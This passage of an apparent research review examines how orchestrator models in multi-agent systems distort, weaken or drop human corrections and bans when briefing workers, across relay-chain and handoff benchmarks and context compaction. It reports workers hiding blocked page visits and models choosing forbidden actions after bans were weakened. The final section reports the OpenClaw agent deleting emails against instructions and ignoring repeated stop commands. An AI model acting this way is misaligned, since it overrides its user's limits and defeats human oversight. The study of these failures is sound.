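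A wrong medium in the brief didn't always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5 still got 60% of the newer books right under forced delegation. Unless it left the medium out of most of those briefs, many workers must have found the right book anyway, or a second brief must have corrected the first.

Still, a single agent can recover from a wrong guess more easily than a worker can. If it searches for a film and finds a novel, it can check the user's request and find that "film" was its own guess. A worker receives "film" as part of the task and can't tell whether the user said it or the orchestrator guessed it.

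### Losses that had nothing to do with wording

Stojanovska and colleagues don't estimate how much of the nine-point gap is due to altered requests, and other problems clearly contributed to it.

Workers didn't report failed page visits. Websites often block automated visitors. A single agent sees when this happens and can try another site, but an orchestrator sees only the worker's final answer, so it may never find out. In one GDP search, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the worker. The worker didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

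On items where a site refused access during the search, single agents were right 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The comparison is imperfect because refusals were more common with delegation and may have affected harder items. But it suggests that an important part of the loss comes from what workers leave out when they report back to the orchestrator, which is the opposite direction to a correction.

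Orchestrators also delegated the same task again after receiving an answer. They did this for 6.6% of answers about older facts and 8.6% of answers about newer ones, often when the first answer was correct. This wastes time and money but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. On the older GDP questions, GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks and still scored at least 0.97.

Orchestrators questioned or rejected only 0.2 to 0.3% of correct answers. In one case, an orchestrator concluded "Subagent is wrong" because it dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2022 from memory, when the worker had correctly reported 2016.

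Altered requests probably matter most for newer books, where the wrong additions are documented and where forced delegation lowered the four models' scores by an average of 17 points. Blocked pages are a more likely explanation for much of GPT-5's collapse on GDP. The researchers tested this by telling workers to report every page they couldn't open. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, while gpt-oss's fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Either workers' failure to report blocked pages explains only a small part of GPT-5's loss, or the orchestrator couldn't do much with the reports.

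They also told models not to repeat equivalent searches. The share of repeats fell slightly for Qwen, from 19.4% to 17.7%, and rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%.

Neither instruction was meant to stop orchestrators from adding details. Stojanovska and colleagues argue that a ban on assumptions could backfire, because some additions help. For example, one orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which let the worker find the right book. That's a fair objection to removing the details, but a brief could keep them, marked as guesses, alongside the user's own words. The study didn't test giving workers the original request.

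### The closest tests of a relayed correction

No published experiment appears to have compared a human correction sent to an orchestrator mid-task with what the workers then received. The closest is a small user study in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a paper about a Microsoft prototype for web tasks and coding. The prototype's orchestrator agrees on a plan with the user, then instructs workers that browse the web, write code or handle files. The user can pause the run and send a message at any time.

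Twelve people spent an hour with the system, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Ten of them changed the plan while the system was working, "with varying degrees of success". Three were disappointed that it hadn't taken up their changes, and one of them complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

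These are real corrections that went through an orchestrator, but the paper gives no success rate and doesn't compare the users' messages with the orchestrator's instructions. When a change had no effect, the orchestrator may have left it out, or the browsing worker may have received it and failed to carry it out. The models were also from 2024 and early 2025.

In a larger test in *Magentic-UI*, accuracy on 162 question-answering tasks rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a simulated user had hints about how to solve them. But this user commented on the initial plan and then helped only when the system asked. The user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so much of the gain may not have depended on the orchestrator relaying anything to worker models.

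Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, tested a research system in which a supervisor divides a topic among several researcher models. The system could ask a simulated user questions before and during the research. They measured success by how closely the final report matched a reference report reflecting the user's preferences. Across seven models and 100 tasks, the reports came closer to the reference in 74.4% of cases and moved further away in 19.9%.

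Some of those declines may be due to chance, since two runs of the same system can produce different reports. Even so, giving the supervisor more information didn't guarantee a better result. In a smaller comparison with two of the models, answers given during planning helped more than answers given during the research, even though the system could ask only one round of questions while planning and up to three later. An orchestrator may find it harder to work new information into a job already under way, or early answers may simply settle bigger questions. These messages are replies to the system's own questions, not corrections, and Feng and colleagues don't compare them with the supervisor's briefs.

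Some developers train orchestrators to handle corrections. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report by the Apodex Team, describes a lead agent trained on examples in which users correct facts, change priorities or restrict sources partway through a task. The agent has to work out what the user's message changes, update a shared task board and notify the affected workers. If it is waiting for reports from workers, the software can wake it to read the message while the workers continue. The report's benchmark scores measure the quality of the finished work, not how accurately the agent passes corrections on.

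Other benchmarks cover related situations. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests what a main agent does when late results from its workers make earlier work invalid. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a user adds requirements step by step and reports software problems directly to the coding agent. To test for distortion, researchers could put an orchestrator between the user and the coding agent, save its briefs, and add a second group of runs in which the workers get the user's reports unchanged.

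### Whether results on initial requests carry over to corrections

An orchestrator will probably handle a correction better than GPT-5 handled the request about *The Night We Met*. That request didn't give the medium, so GPT-5 filled it in from memory. A correction such as "Stop changing the public API" leaves much less to fill in. Corrections are also recent and explicit, and they often rule out the assumption that caused the mistake. If the user had replied "I meant the novel", GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to send another worker to look up the song.

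But if a developer writes "No, use the other service", the orchestrator has to infer which service the developer means and name it for the worker. GPT-5 made its mistake when filling in this kind of unstated detail. The model also learned nothing in training about a developer's private code, just as it learned nothing about a book published after its cutoff. The orchestrator does have the conversation, and perhaps the code, to go by, so it has less need to guess than GPT-5 did.

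A correction also tends to contradict what the orchestrator already assumes, and models can acknowledge a change without acting on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a single agent that was comparing walking and driving times on a map website when the user told it to start from a different place. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. An orchestrator would also have to update its plan and its earlier briefs.

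The mechanism probably carries over, but at different rates. Orchestrators are likely to add wrong details to corrections that leave something open, and much less likely to add them to corrections that explicitly ban something. The 4 to 6% figure describes one model's guesses about titles it had never seen, and a better orchestrator may write better briefs. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, replacing a Llama 4 Maverick orchestrator with Claude 4 Sonnet raised the success rate from 8.5% to 18.3% with the same Llama workers. The paper attributes the gain to clearer subgoals and better criticism of the workers' output.

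The greater danger with an explicit ban is that the orchestrator softens it or leaves it out. The search study can't show how often that happens, because its requests were lists of facts to look up and contained no bans or approval rules.

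## Missing and surplus information in orchestrators' prompts to workers

An orchestrator that relays a ban has to decide which workers need it and how to word it. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these decisions. Language models were given a set of instructions and asked to write a prompt for each worker, containing what that worker needed and nothing else. The models had all the instructions from the start and no human changed them partway through, so any conclusion about corrections is an inference.

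### How the test works

Each of the 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six workers and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of text in shuffled order. In one scenario, a theorist and a coder, each with a reviewer, work on a mathematical problem while a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. The fragments include the background to the problem, rules for each job and an instruction to report back after every turn. The dispatcher doesn't need the reporting instruction, because it receives the reports.

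Every scenario also contains a distractor, a fragment that no worker needs. A typical one gives advice on writing prompts, such as naming tags consistently, which may help the orchestrator but is no use to a coder.

The models handled each scenario in two formats. In the assignment format, they only listed which fragments each worker should get. In the writing format, they wrote the prompts. A model that does well in the assignment format but badly in the writing format may be able to identify what a worker needs and still leave it out of the prompt.

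A program scored the written prompts by searching for each fragment's distinctive words and phrases. It agreed with human labels on 712 of 716 test items, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can count a good paraphrase as missing. It probably also overlooks some weakened instructions, because a model could copy a long fragment, change only "never" to "avoid", and still keep most of the distinctive phrases. The benchmark is therefore better at measuring whether an instruction reached the right worker than whether it kept its force.

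### How well the models did

A model passes a scenario only if every worker gets everything it needs and nothing extra. Across 33 models and both formats, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%.

These rates understate how well the models pass on any single instruction. The table gives results for written prompts from six of the models.

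| Model | Scenarios passed | Needed information included | Included information that belonged there | Distractor copies per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.8% | 95.4% | 92.2% | 71.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.1% | 93.9% | 94.6% | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.4% | 57.6% | 95.4% | 34.1 |
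| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 86.4 |

Opus 4.8 passed a tenth of the scenarios but included slightly more of the needed information than GPT-5.5 did. The published rates imply Opus 4.8 added just under 0.9 unneeded fragments per scenario, nearly all of them the distractor. Tips about tag names would clutter a worker's prompt but wouldn't give it the wrong job.

For corrections, the share of needed information that models left out matters more than the pass rate. Five of the six models in the table left out 5 to 7%. If three workers needed a correction and each brief had an independent 6% chance of omitting it, at least one worker would miss it about 17% of the time. The real omission rate for corrections could be higher or lower.

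Sonnet 5 is the exception. It assigned 94.4% of the needed fragments correctly when it only had to list them, but its written prompts contained only 57.6%, by the program's count. The scores don't show whether it dropped many fragments while writing or paraphrased them so freely that the program no longer recognised them.

The researchers had three smaller models plan before composing the prompts by writing a hidden list of what each worker needed and why. None of them passed more scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost stopped copying the distractor, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini copied it about twice as often as before.

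### What each kind of error would do to a correction

Sun and colleagues describe several recurring errors that could each also affect the invented developer's correction about the public API, the tests and billing.

The hardest error to notice is a tidy prompt that lacks necessary background. In the mathematical scenario, for example, a code reviewer might get the review rules and the scoring scale but not the problem context. On average, the 27 models failed to assign shared background to workers that produce something 12.1% to 38.7% of the time, depending on how the team was arranged. For reviewers, the rate ranged from 17.3% to 44.9%, and it was higher than for the producing workers in nine of the ten arrangements.

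The developer's API ban is like shared background, because several workers need it. Leaving it out of a reviewer's brief could do more harm than leaving it out of another worker's, since a reviewer told about the ban could still catch a violation.

Sending an instruction to the wrong worker harms the work of both the worker that needed it and the one that received it. In one arrangement, one pair of workers writes and reviews a plan in `PLAN.md` while another pair writes and reviews the solution in `SOLUTION.md`. Some models swapped the instructions for the two files. If an orchestrator sent the billing rule to the worker writing tests, the worker updating the billing code would carry on without asking for approval, and the test worker might wait for approval it didn't need.

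Models also sometimes put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where a worker sees it only after opening the file and no longer needs it. For example, an orchestrator might save the developer's correction in `CORRECTIONS.md` under the line "Read this before making any changes" but not mention the file in its message to the workers. Workers that are already running would have no reason to look for the file, and any that had read it earlier might not reopen it after an update.

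The last error is a ban on something the worker would never have considered. Sun and colleagues compare it to telling someone not to think about elephants. An orchestrator might respond to the billing rule by telling a worker that only checks spelling not to alter payment calculations. This wastes space and could draw the worker's attention to code it had no reason to open. The benchmark never runs the workers, so it can't show how often such bans backfire, and the paper doesn't count the bans.

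An orchestrator that tries hard to avoid needless bans could also drop necessary ones, such as the API ban in the brief for the worker assigned to the tests. Sending a human's correction to a worker that doesn't need it is usually safer than omitting it from the brief of one that does.

### Missing and leaked information in different arrangements

In the arrangement with the plan and solution files, Sun and colleagues report a missing rate of 7.6% and a leak rate of 23.7% for a single fragment, an instruction about handing over one of the two files, averaged over 27 models. Because both figures describe only that fragment, they don't show that orchestrators in general send surplus information three times as often as they leave something out. The matching instruction for the other file had similar rates, 9.6% missing and 26.6% leaked. The two instructions share most of their wording, which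 makes them unusually easy to mix up.

A variant of the same arrangement adds parallel candidates for part of the work. In this variant, the first instruction was missing at a rate of 9.8% and leaked at a rate of 0.7%. For the second, the rates were 17.0% and 7.6%. Omissions were therefore more common than leaks in the variant, but less common in the original arrangement. The variant's role descriptions may have made it clearer who owned which file, but the paper doesn't test this.

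The headline leakage figure of 217.9% means that, in the assignment format, models made an average of about 2.2 unneeded assignments per scenario, counting each worker separately. GPT-5.5's figure was 49.1%, or about one for every two scenarios, and almost all of those were instructions meant for another role. Claude Fable 5 had a similar total of 39.5%, but nearly all of its unneeded assignments were of the distractor. Only GPT-5.5's errors resemble a correction sent to the wrong worker, and they mostly disappeared when it wrote the prompts itself.

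Larger teams were generally harder, but the producing worker missed the shared background most often in the smallest team, which has just a coder and a reviewer. Using fewer workers would give an orchestrator fewer briefs to get right, but it wouldn't guarantee that each brief is complete.

### Sending everything to everyone

An orchestrator could avoid omissions by copying every instruction to every worker. Sun and colleagues calculated that this policy would pass 0.0% of the scenarios. It would include all the needed information, but it fails under the test's rules because every scenario contains a distractor that no worker should get. The result doesn't show that workers with too much information would do worse work.

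A better reason for caution is that sometimes a worker must not see certain information. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer and could then write code that passes them without solving the underlying problem. Another reason is that a worker can mistake surplus instructions for its own, as happened when Codex workers with a full conversation history got stuck on a rule meant for the orchestrator.

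Orchestrators also give workers access to too many files. In *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each managed the same pool of workers on 41 office-style scenarios. Under every model, workers opened on average less than half of the files they could access. The extra access didn't help the teams complete more tasks. This evidence is about permissions, though, and an unopened file takes up no space in a worker's context window, unlike a surplus paragraph in its brief.

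An orchestrator has more reason to send a correction to many workers than it does for most information, because corrections are usually short and missing one can cause serious problems. But if every worker received the developer's whole message, "Stop changing the public API. Fix the tests inside the module", a worker writing documentation might start repairing tests. The orchestrator could safely send the API ban to all the workers, but it needs to name who should fix the tests. Whether it should forward the human's exact words or summarise them is a separate choice.

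### What happened when the workers ran

*PerspectiveGap* leaves open whether a missing detail harms the finished work. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example. Its orchestrators interviewed a simulated business client and then had a coding worker build an AI application. The worker saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it and any files already in the workspace. In three of the seven tasks, the application had to read attachments from a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's standing instructions included this name, so the example involves an interface detail rather than a human correction.

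In 29 of the 126 builds for those tasks (23.0%), no message to the worker contained the field name and the finished code never used it. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 told the worker that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The worker guessed several other field names, so the application never received the contract it was supposed to check. The orchestrator's paraphrase was readable, but the code needed the exact name. A correction that names a particular function or folder could fail in the same way.

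Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in one task, compliance review, whose specification has no section describing the interface. Affected builds of that task scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Some of that gap may be due to weaker models, which lost the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it. This is encouraging for newer models, but 18 builds are too few to rule out a loss rate of several per cent, and the researchers could reliably measure only this one detail. They plan to give the worker the specification as a file.

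The *MS-Eval* benchmark covers other recent models but examines when they use workers and what jobs they assign them. Ding and colleagues marked in advance which of 166 office and research tasks would benefit from workers and what each worker should do. They then ran eight models on the tasks in a modified version of Kimi-Code, an open-source coding tool. They didn't score the contents of the briefs, so their results can't confirm the omission rates in *PerspectiveGap*.

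The models often delegated when they didn't need to or failed to delegate when they did. GPT-5.6 Sol started workers in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need any, while MiniMax-M3 failed to use them in 79.7% of the tasks that did. GLM-5.3 came closest to the expected division of work, scoring 51.1% on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary subtasks. The researchers devised the expected plans themselves, so a different but sensible division could lose points.

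GPT-5.6 Sol had the third-highest pass rate in *PerspectiveGap*, but its success rate in *MS-Eval* was 21.7 percentage points lower with workers than without. Writing well-targeted prompts evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to delegate. Unnecessary delegation also complicates corrections, because each extra worker is another possible recipient that the orchestrator has to keep track of.

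With workers, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of these failures to errors that spread from one worker's output to later work. In one run, the data-analysis worker's summary lacked important details, and the workers that wrote the spreadsheet and e-mail relied on it. The researchers also list drift from the task's specification as a cause of failure, but they group it with other problems such as wrong tool use, so its frequency is unknown.

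Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max each gained 10.2 points when they could delegate, though much of Kimi K3's gain came from tasks in which it did the work itself.

Xiong and colleagues tested something closer to a change partway through a job by adding or replacing files between some rounds of a scenario, in ways that changed later answers. Orchestrators sometimes kept using the old information. In a product launch scenario, one acknowledged a pending correction in the conversation but never put it into the finished work. This is a single case, and the paper doesn't establish whether the orchestrator failed to tell a worker or failed to revise the document.

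## Messages passed through a chain of models

In larger systems, the orchestrator may brief a sub-orchestrator, which divides its share of the work and writes briefs for its own workers. Claude Code allows three layers of workers by default, so a correction could go through three rewrites before it reaches the model that edits the code. If each rewrite loses a little of the correction, deep systems will pass on corrections much less reliably than shallow ones.

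One way to estimate the loss along a chain is to assume that every hop loses the same share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which each model passes on 97% of what the human intended. About 85.9% (0.97⁵) remains after five hops, a loss of 14.1%, and the loss reaches 26.3% after ten. The 3% loss per hop is an assumption, though, and experiments with real chains suggest that losses are rarely the same at every hop.

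### Relaying twelve facts

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a chain of orchestrators. A program generated short briefs about software migrations, incident response and logistics. Each contained twelve invented facts, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain, which step comes first and which actions are forbidden. One model rewrote the brief, the next saw only that version and rewrote it again, and so on for six hops. Zeng instructed every model to re-issue the complete message. Nobody changed the brief partway through, so the experiment covers initial instructions, not corrections.

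Zeng compared five formats:

- **Free prose**, with no further requirements.
- **Precise prose**, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly.
- **JSON**, a structured text format, with six fixed fields that included one for constraints and one for prohibitions.
- **Triples**, which are lines that give a subject, a relation and an object.
- **Key-value lines**, such as `deadline_days: 5`, with a separate label for each fact.

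After each hop, a grading model answered twelve questions from the latest message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. The strong relay model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format after six hops. Key-value lines had that lowest score, which is about one lost fact for every three briefs. With precise prose, the model lost no facts in 100 briefs. With JSON, it kept 99.8%, but the messages were about a third longer.

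A real orchestrator has other work to do while it passes messages on, so Zeng ran a version in which each model first explained which part of the brief was most urgent. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but the share of facts retained changed by less than two percentage points in every format. This extra task is light compared with managing several workers and a changing plan.

### Why the first rewrite matters most

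If the key-value messages had fallen to 97.3% over six hops with equal proportional losses, each hop would have kept about 99.5% (the sixth root of 0.973). At that rate, a chain of twelve hops would end at about 94.7%.

The key-value messages were already at about 97.3% after the first hop and stayed there. The model lost facts when it converted the original prose into the new format, then copied the facts that remained. If this pattern continued, twelve hops would also end near 97.3%, and cutting a chain from six hops to one would prevent almost no loss. Free prose was the only format that kept declining, by 0.4 points over the six hops. A partial repeat with a second strong model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, showed the same pattern.

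The 99.5% figure is correct as an average, but it doesn't show that most of the loss occurred in the first brief. A designer who relied on it might therefore choose the wrong remedy, such as removing layers or checking every message against the previous one.

Suppose the orchestrator misreads "Fix the tests inside the module" and tells workers to edit only the test files. If every later model copies that mistake exactly, comparing each brief with the one before it won't reveal the error. Someone would have to compare a brief with the human's message. An early mistake also affects more workers. If the orchestrator instructs three sub-orchestrators and each of them instructs three workers, a misreading at the top reaches nine workers, while a mistake in one of the final briefs reaches one.

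Zeng measured facts that went missing in the first rewrite, not misreadings, so this is an inference. It has some support from *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which examined chains of models with fixed roles, starting with a planner. The vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan. However, the tests used benchmark questions with no human corrections, and planners made fewer such mistakes on code generation.

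### Message formats with a weak relay

Developers sometimes use small models for routine steps because they cost less. Zeng repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that ran on a single consumer graphics card and is far weaker than the models that manage workers in current coding tools. The table gives the percentage of facts whose original wording was still in the message.

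| Format | After one hop | After six hops | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 94.7 | 81.5 | 13.2 |
| JSON | 84.2 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 | 16.6 |
| Triples | 83.0 | 64.5 | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5 | 59.3 | 13.2 |

Format matters much more here. By the grading model's count, the best and worst formats differed by 20.5 points after six hops, compared with 2.3 points for the strong relay.

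The assumption of equal losses works fairly well for precise prose, which lost 5.3% of the facts at the first hop and about 3% on average at each later hop. It fails badly for JSON, which lost 15.8% at the first hop and about 1% at each later hop. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place, but the model may also just have been trained on a lot of JSON.

Precise prose was still ahead of JSON after six hops, by 1.5 points in the table and by 6.3 points on the grading model's count. If losses continued at the same rates, JSON would overtake it at about the seventh hop on the table's figures, or after nine or ten on the grading model's. Either way, this evidence gives little reason to prefer JSON in a system with two or three layers.

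For three of the formats, the grading model's scores were 3 to 5 points lower than counts of surviving wording. Zeng thinks the weak model probably kept the words but mixed up how they related to one another. Such an error would be dangerous in a correction. For example, "Ask me before changing the public API, and stop touching billing" contains nearly all the important words of the developer's message, but it allows API changes with approval and bans billing changes outright.

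### A wrong name in the middle of a chain

Zeng also tested whether a structured format helps models recover from an error. After the third hop, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with someone else's. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. The weak model then relayed both the altered and the unaltered version for three more hops.

The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format (97% with JSON). The right name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered versions, so the model copied the wrong name about as faithfully as the right one. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage in any format, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose.

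A later model couldn't have corrected this error in any format, because nothing else in the brief contradicted the new name. Including a reason with a correction may help a later model detect an error. If the orchestrator wrongly told workers to preserve only internal functions but kept the developer's reason, "because the mobile app calls these functions", a worker might notice that the instruction didn't fit the reason. Zeng didn't test errors of this kind.

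### What a hundred rewrites did to ordinary texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found much greater losses. They sent texts through 100 hops of Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains for each condition. Every model received the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The table gives a main result from each of their five experiments.

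| Text | At the start | After 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| A news article about library renovations | 26 tracked details | 8.8 details on average |
| Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to extremely certain | Assertiveness from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10 | All ten close to 4.4 |
| A discussion of data privacy | Three points of view | 0.91 points of view on average |
| Debates about housing and a campus speaker | Two strong and two weak arguments in each | 25% of the key terms of strong arguments, 14% of those of weak ones |
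| Posts about a new job, with varying emotional intensity | 6.75 out of 7 for the most intense post | 3.65 |

In the news article, the city's name survived in every chain. Half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", disappeared after one hop, and half of the quotations disappeared within three. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

These losses also came early. Only about a third of the details remained after 20 hops, and the messages changed little afterwards. If the chains had lost an equal share at each hop and ended with the same 34% after 100 hops, they would have kept about 98.9% of the details each time, and 81% would have remained after 20 hops.

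The fifth experiment included posts that each expressed one emotion. A language model still recognised anxiety in 96% of the anxious posts after 100 hops, but in 27% after a final model rewrote them for a human reader. That final rewrite resembles a report to the user more than a brief to a worker.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave the texts to human readers. Those who read the rewritten news article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. Yet readers found the rewritten sweetener texts more credible than the originals. A developer reading an orchestrator's brief could also mistake smooth writing for accuracy.

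The sweetener experiment has the clearest implications for corrections because it measured strength separately from subject matter. The tentative texts became firmer by up to 1.78 points, and the confident ones became weaker by up to 2.60. If instructions change in the same way, "Never change the public API" could weaken to "Avoid changing the public API", and "Maybe leave billing alone for now" could become a firm rule. But some of the confident texts made absurd claims, such as that weight loss was a "biological certainty", and a model has good reason to tone those down. A ban expresses a decision rather than a factual claim, so it can't be exaggerated in the same way, and the model may leave it unchanged.

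### How both results can hold

Zeng asked for the complete message, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. A model that has to pick out what matters will naturally drop a vote count or a quotation. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) supports this explanation, because open-ended instructions in its chains pulled texts towards common patterns more strongly than constrained ones did.

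Zeng similarly argues that two other studies got different results because the models in their chains had to transform the content, not just restate it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated documents into other languages and back, and small changes accumulated into larger ones. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) found that accuracy on a delegated task fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

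The two experiments also measured different things. A model either keeps a port number or loses it, but it can keep the subject of a rule while changing its strength, exceptions or source. If one of Zeng's models had changed "must finish within five days" to "should ideally finish within five days", a question about the number of days would still have received the right answer. A message could therefore score well on Zeng's test while losing the qualities that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured.

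The models and the lengths of the chains also differed, so it's impossible to say how much each difference contributed. Models other than Gemini also drop hedges. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI removed them in a single step while condensing information for an agent's memory, though smaller and open models kept some.

An orchestrator is probably closer to Zeng's relay when it passes on one short correction, especially if it has instructions to preserve everything. It is closer to Ghafouri and Ferrara's when it condenses a long exchange with the human and decides which parts a worker needs.

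A strict length limit can make repeated rewriting more damaging. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents explore small text-based worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in these chains than as a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history. When the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest.

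Most of the damage in Liu's chains therefore came from summarising summaries, whereas most of the damage in Zeng's chains with a strong relay came from the first rewrite. This is probably because Liu's agents had to work out the rules over several rounds, and an early writer couldn't pass on a rule it hadn't discovered. A human correction is usually complete when it arrives, so Liu's result matters more for what the models learn while carrying out the correction, such as which functions the mobile app uses.

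### Bans and approval rules in a handoff

Neither Zeng nor Ghafouri and Ferrara tested mid-task corrections. Zeng's briefs included prohibitions, such as one on rolling back a database schema, but Zeng scored them with the other facts and gave no separate figure. Ghafouri and Ferrara used news, opinions and personal posts rather than instructions to a worker.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a closer match to the developer's billing rule, standing rules that block an action until someone approves it. In one scenario, nobody may send a document to a vendor before a security review. One model identified the missing approval, another wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy.

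When the handoff kept the rule in its original structured form, the third model never chose a forbidden action. After "multihop compression", 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the rule as binding, and the third model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. A handoff could mention the missing approval but describe it as a formality.

The 97.2% doesn't estimate how often real chains weaken a ban, because a single model wrote the whole simulated chain in one response and the researchers designed the handoff conditions to test specific ways a rule might erode. They also set up the acting model to treat caveats as non-blocking. The experiment is better evidence of what a handoff needs to contain.

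When the compressed handoff kept a fixed structure, the share of weakened rules fell to 27.8%, and the third model chose no forbidden actions. In a separate test with damaged handoffs, adding an explicit stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while stating only that approval was missing left them at 73.4%. So a worker that reads "The developer hasn't approved any billing changes" may still edit the billing code, and the brief should also tell it not to edit that code until the developer agrees. These results support a separate prohibitions field more strongly than Zeng's do, because Sun, Wang and colleagues measured whether the rule remained binding.

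A sub-orchestrator may also have to write a brief long after it received a ban. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested single models in long conversations, with no relay. The worst-affected model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25. It followed instructions to include something in its replies 100% of the time throughout, possibly because each reply gave it an example to follow in the next, whereas obeying a ban leaves no example in the text. A sub-orchestrator could similarly include the API ban in its first few briefs but omit it from a much later one.

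## Instructions lost when an agent summarises its own history

In a long session, an orchestrator can also lose a correction altogether, because the software around the model periodically replaces the conversation with a short summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary omits the correction, the orchestrator can't include it in later briefs.

### How compaction removes a correction

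The software starts compaction when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens (short pieces of text). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at 90 to 95% of the context window. The software asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise what has happened and what comes next. It then replaces the conversation with a fresh window containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next compaction summarises a history that begins with the first summary, so anything the first summary omitted is lost unless someone repeats it.

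Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had two open-weight models summarise histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, about the same length as summaries of histories a tenth as long. In a long session, each instruction therefore shares the same space with far more material.

Suppose the orchestrator in the invented example relays the developer's correction to its three workers and then compacts its history. Its summary might read "Overhauling the orders module. Tests partly fixed. Next: update the billing code to match." This is accurate and useful, but it leaves out the developer's ban. The three running workers still have the ban in their context windows, but the orchestrator will brief the next worker without it and have that worker edit the billing code without asking anyone. The developer can still see the correction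 in the chat, so they have no reason to repeat it.

Re-reading its own files doesn't help an agent much in recovering a forgotten correction, though it often works for other details. The code in the example is full of renamed functions that follow the plan the developer rejected, and no file records the objection. Some systems save the full conversation to disk before compaction, but the orchestrator would need some sign that something was missing before it looked there.

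### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known report of an instruction lost this way comes from Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, access to her email. On 23 February 2026 she described the result on X, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the posts had close to 10 million views by early March.

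Yue had asked the agent to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

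Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her without confirming it. Another possible cause is that an instruction to "be proactive" remained in the agent's files. Yue had tried to delete all such instructions but said she might have missed one.

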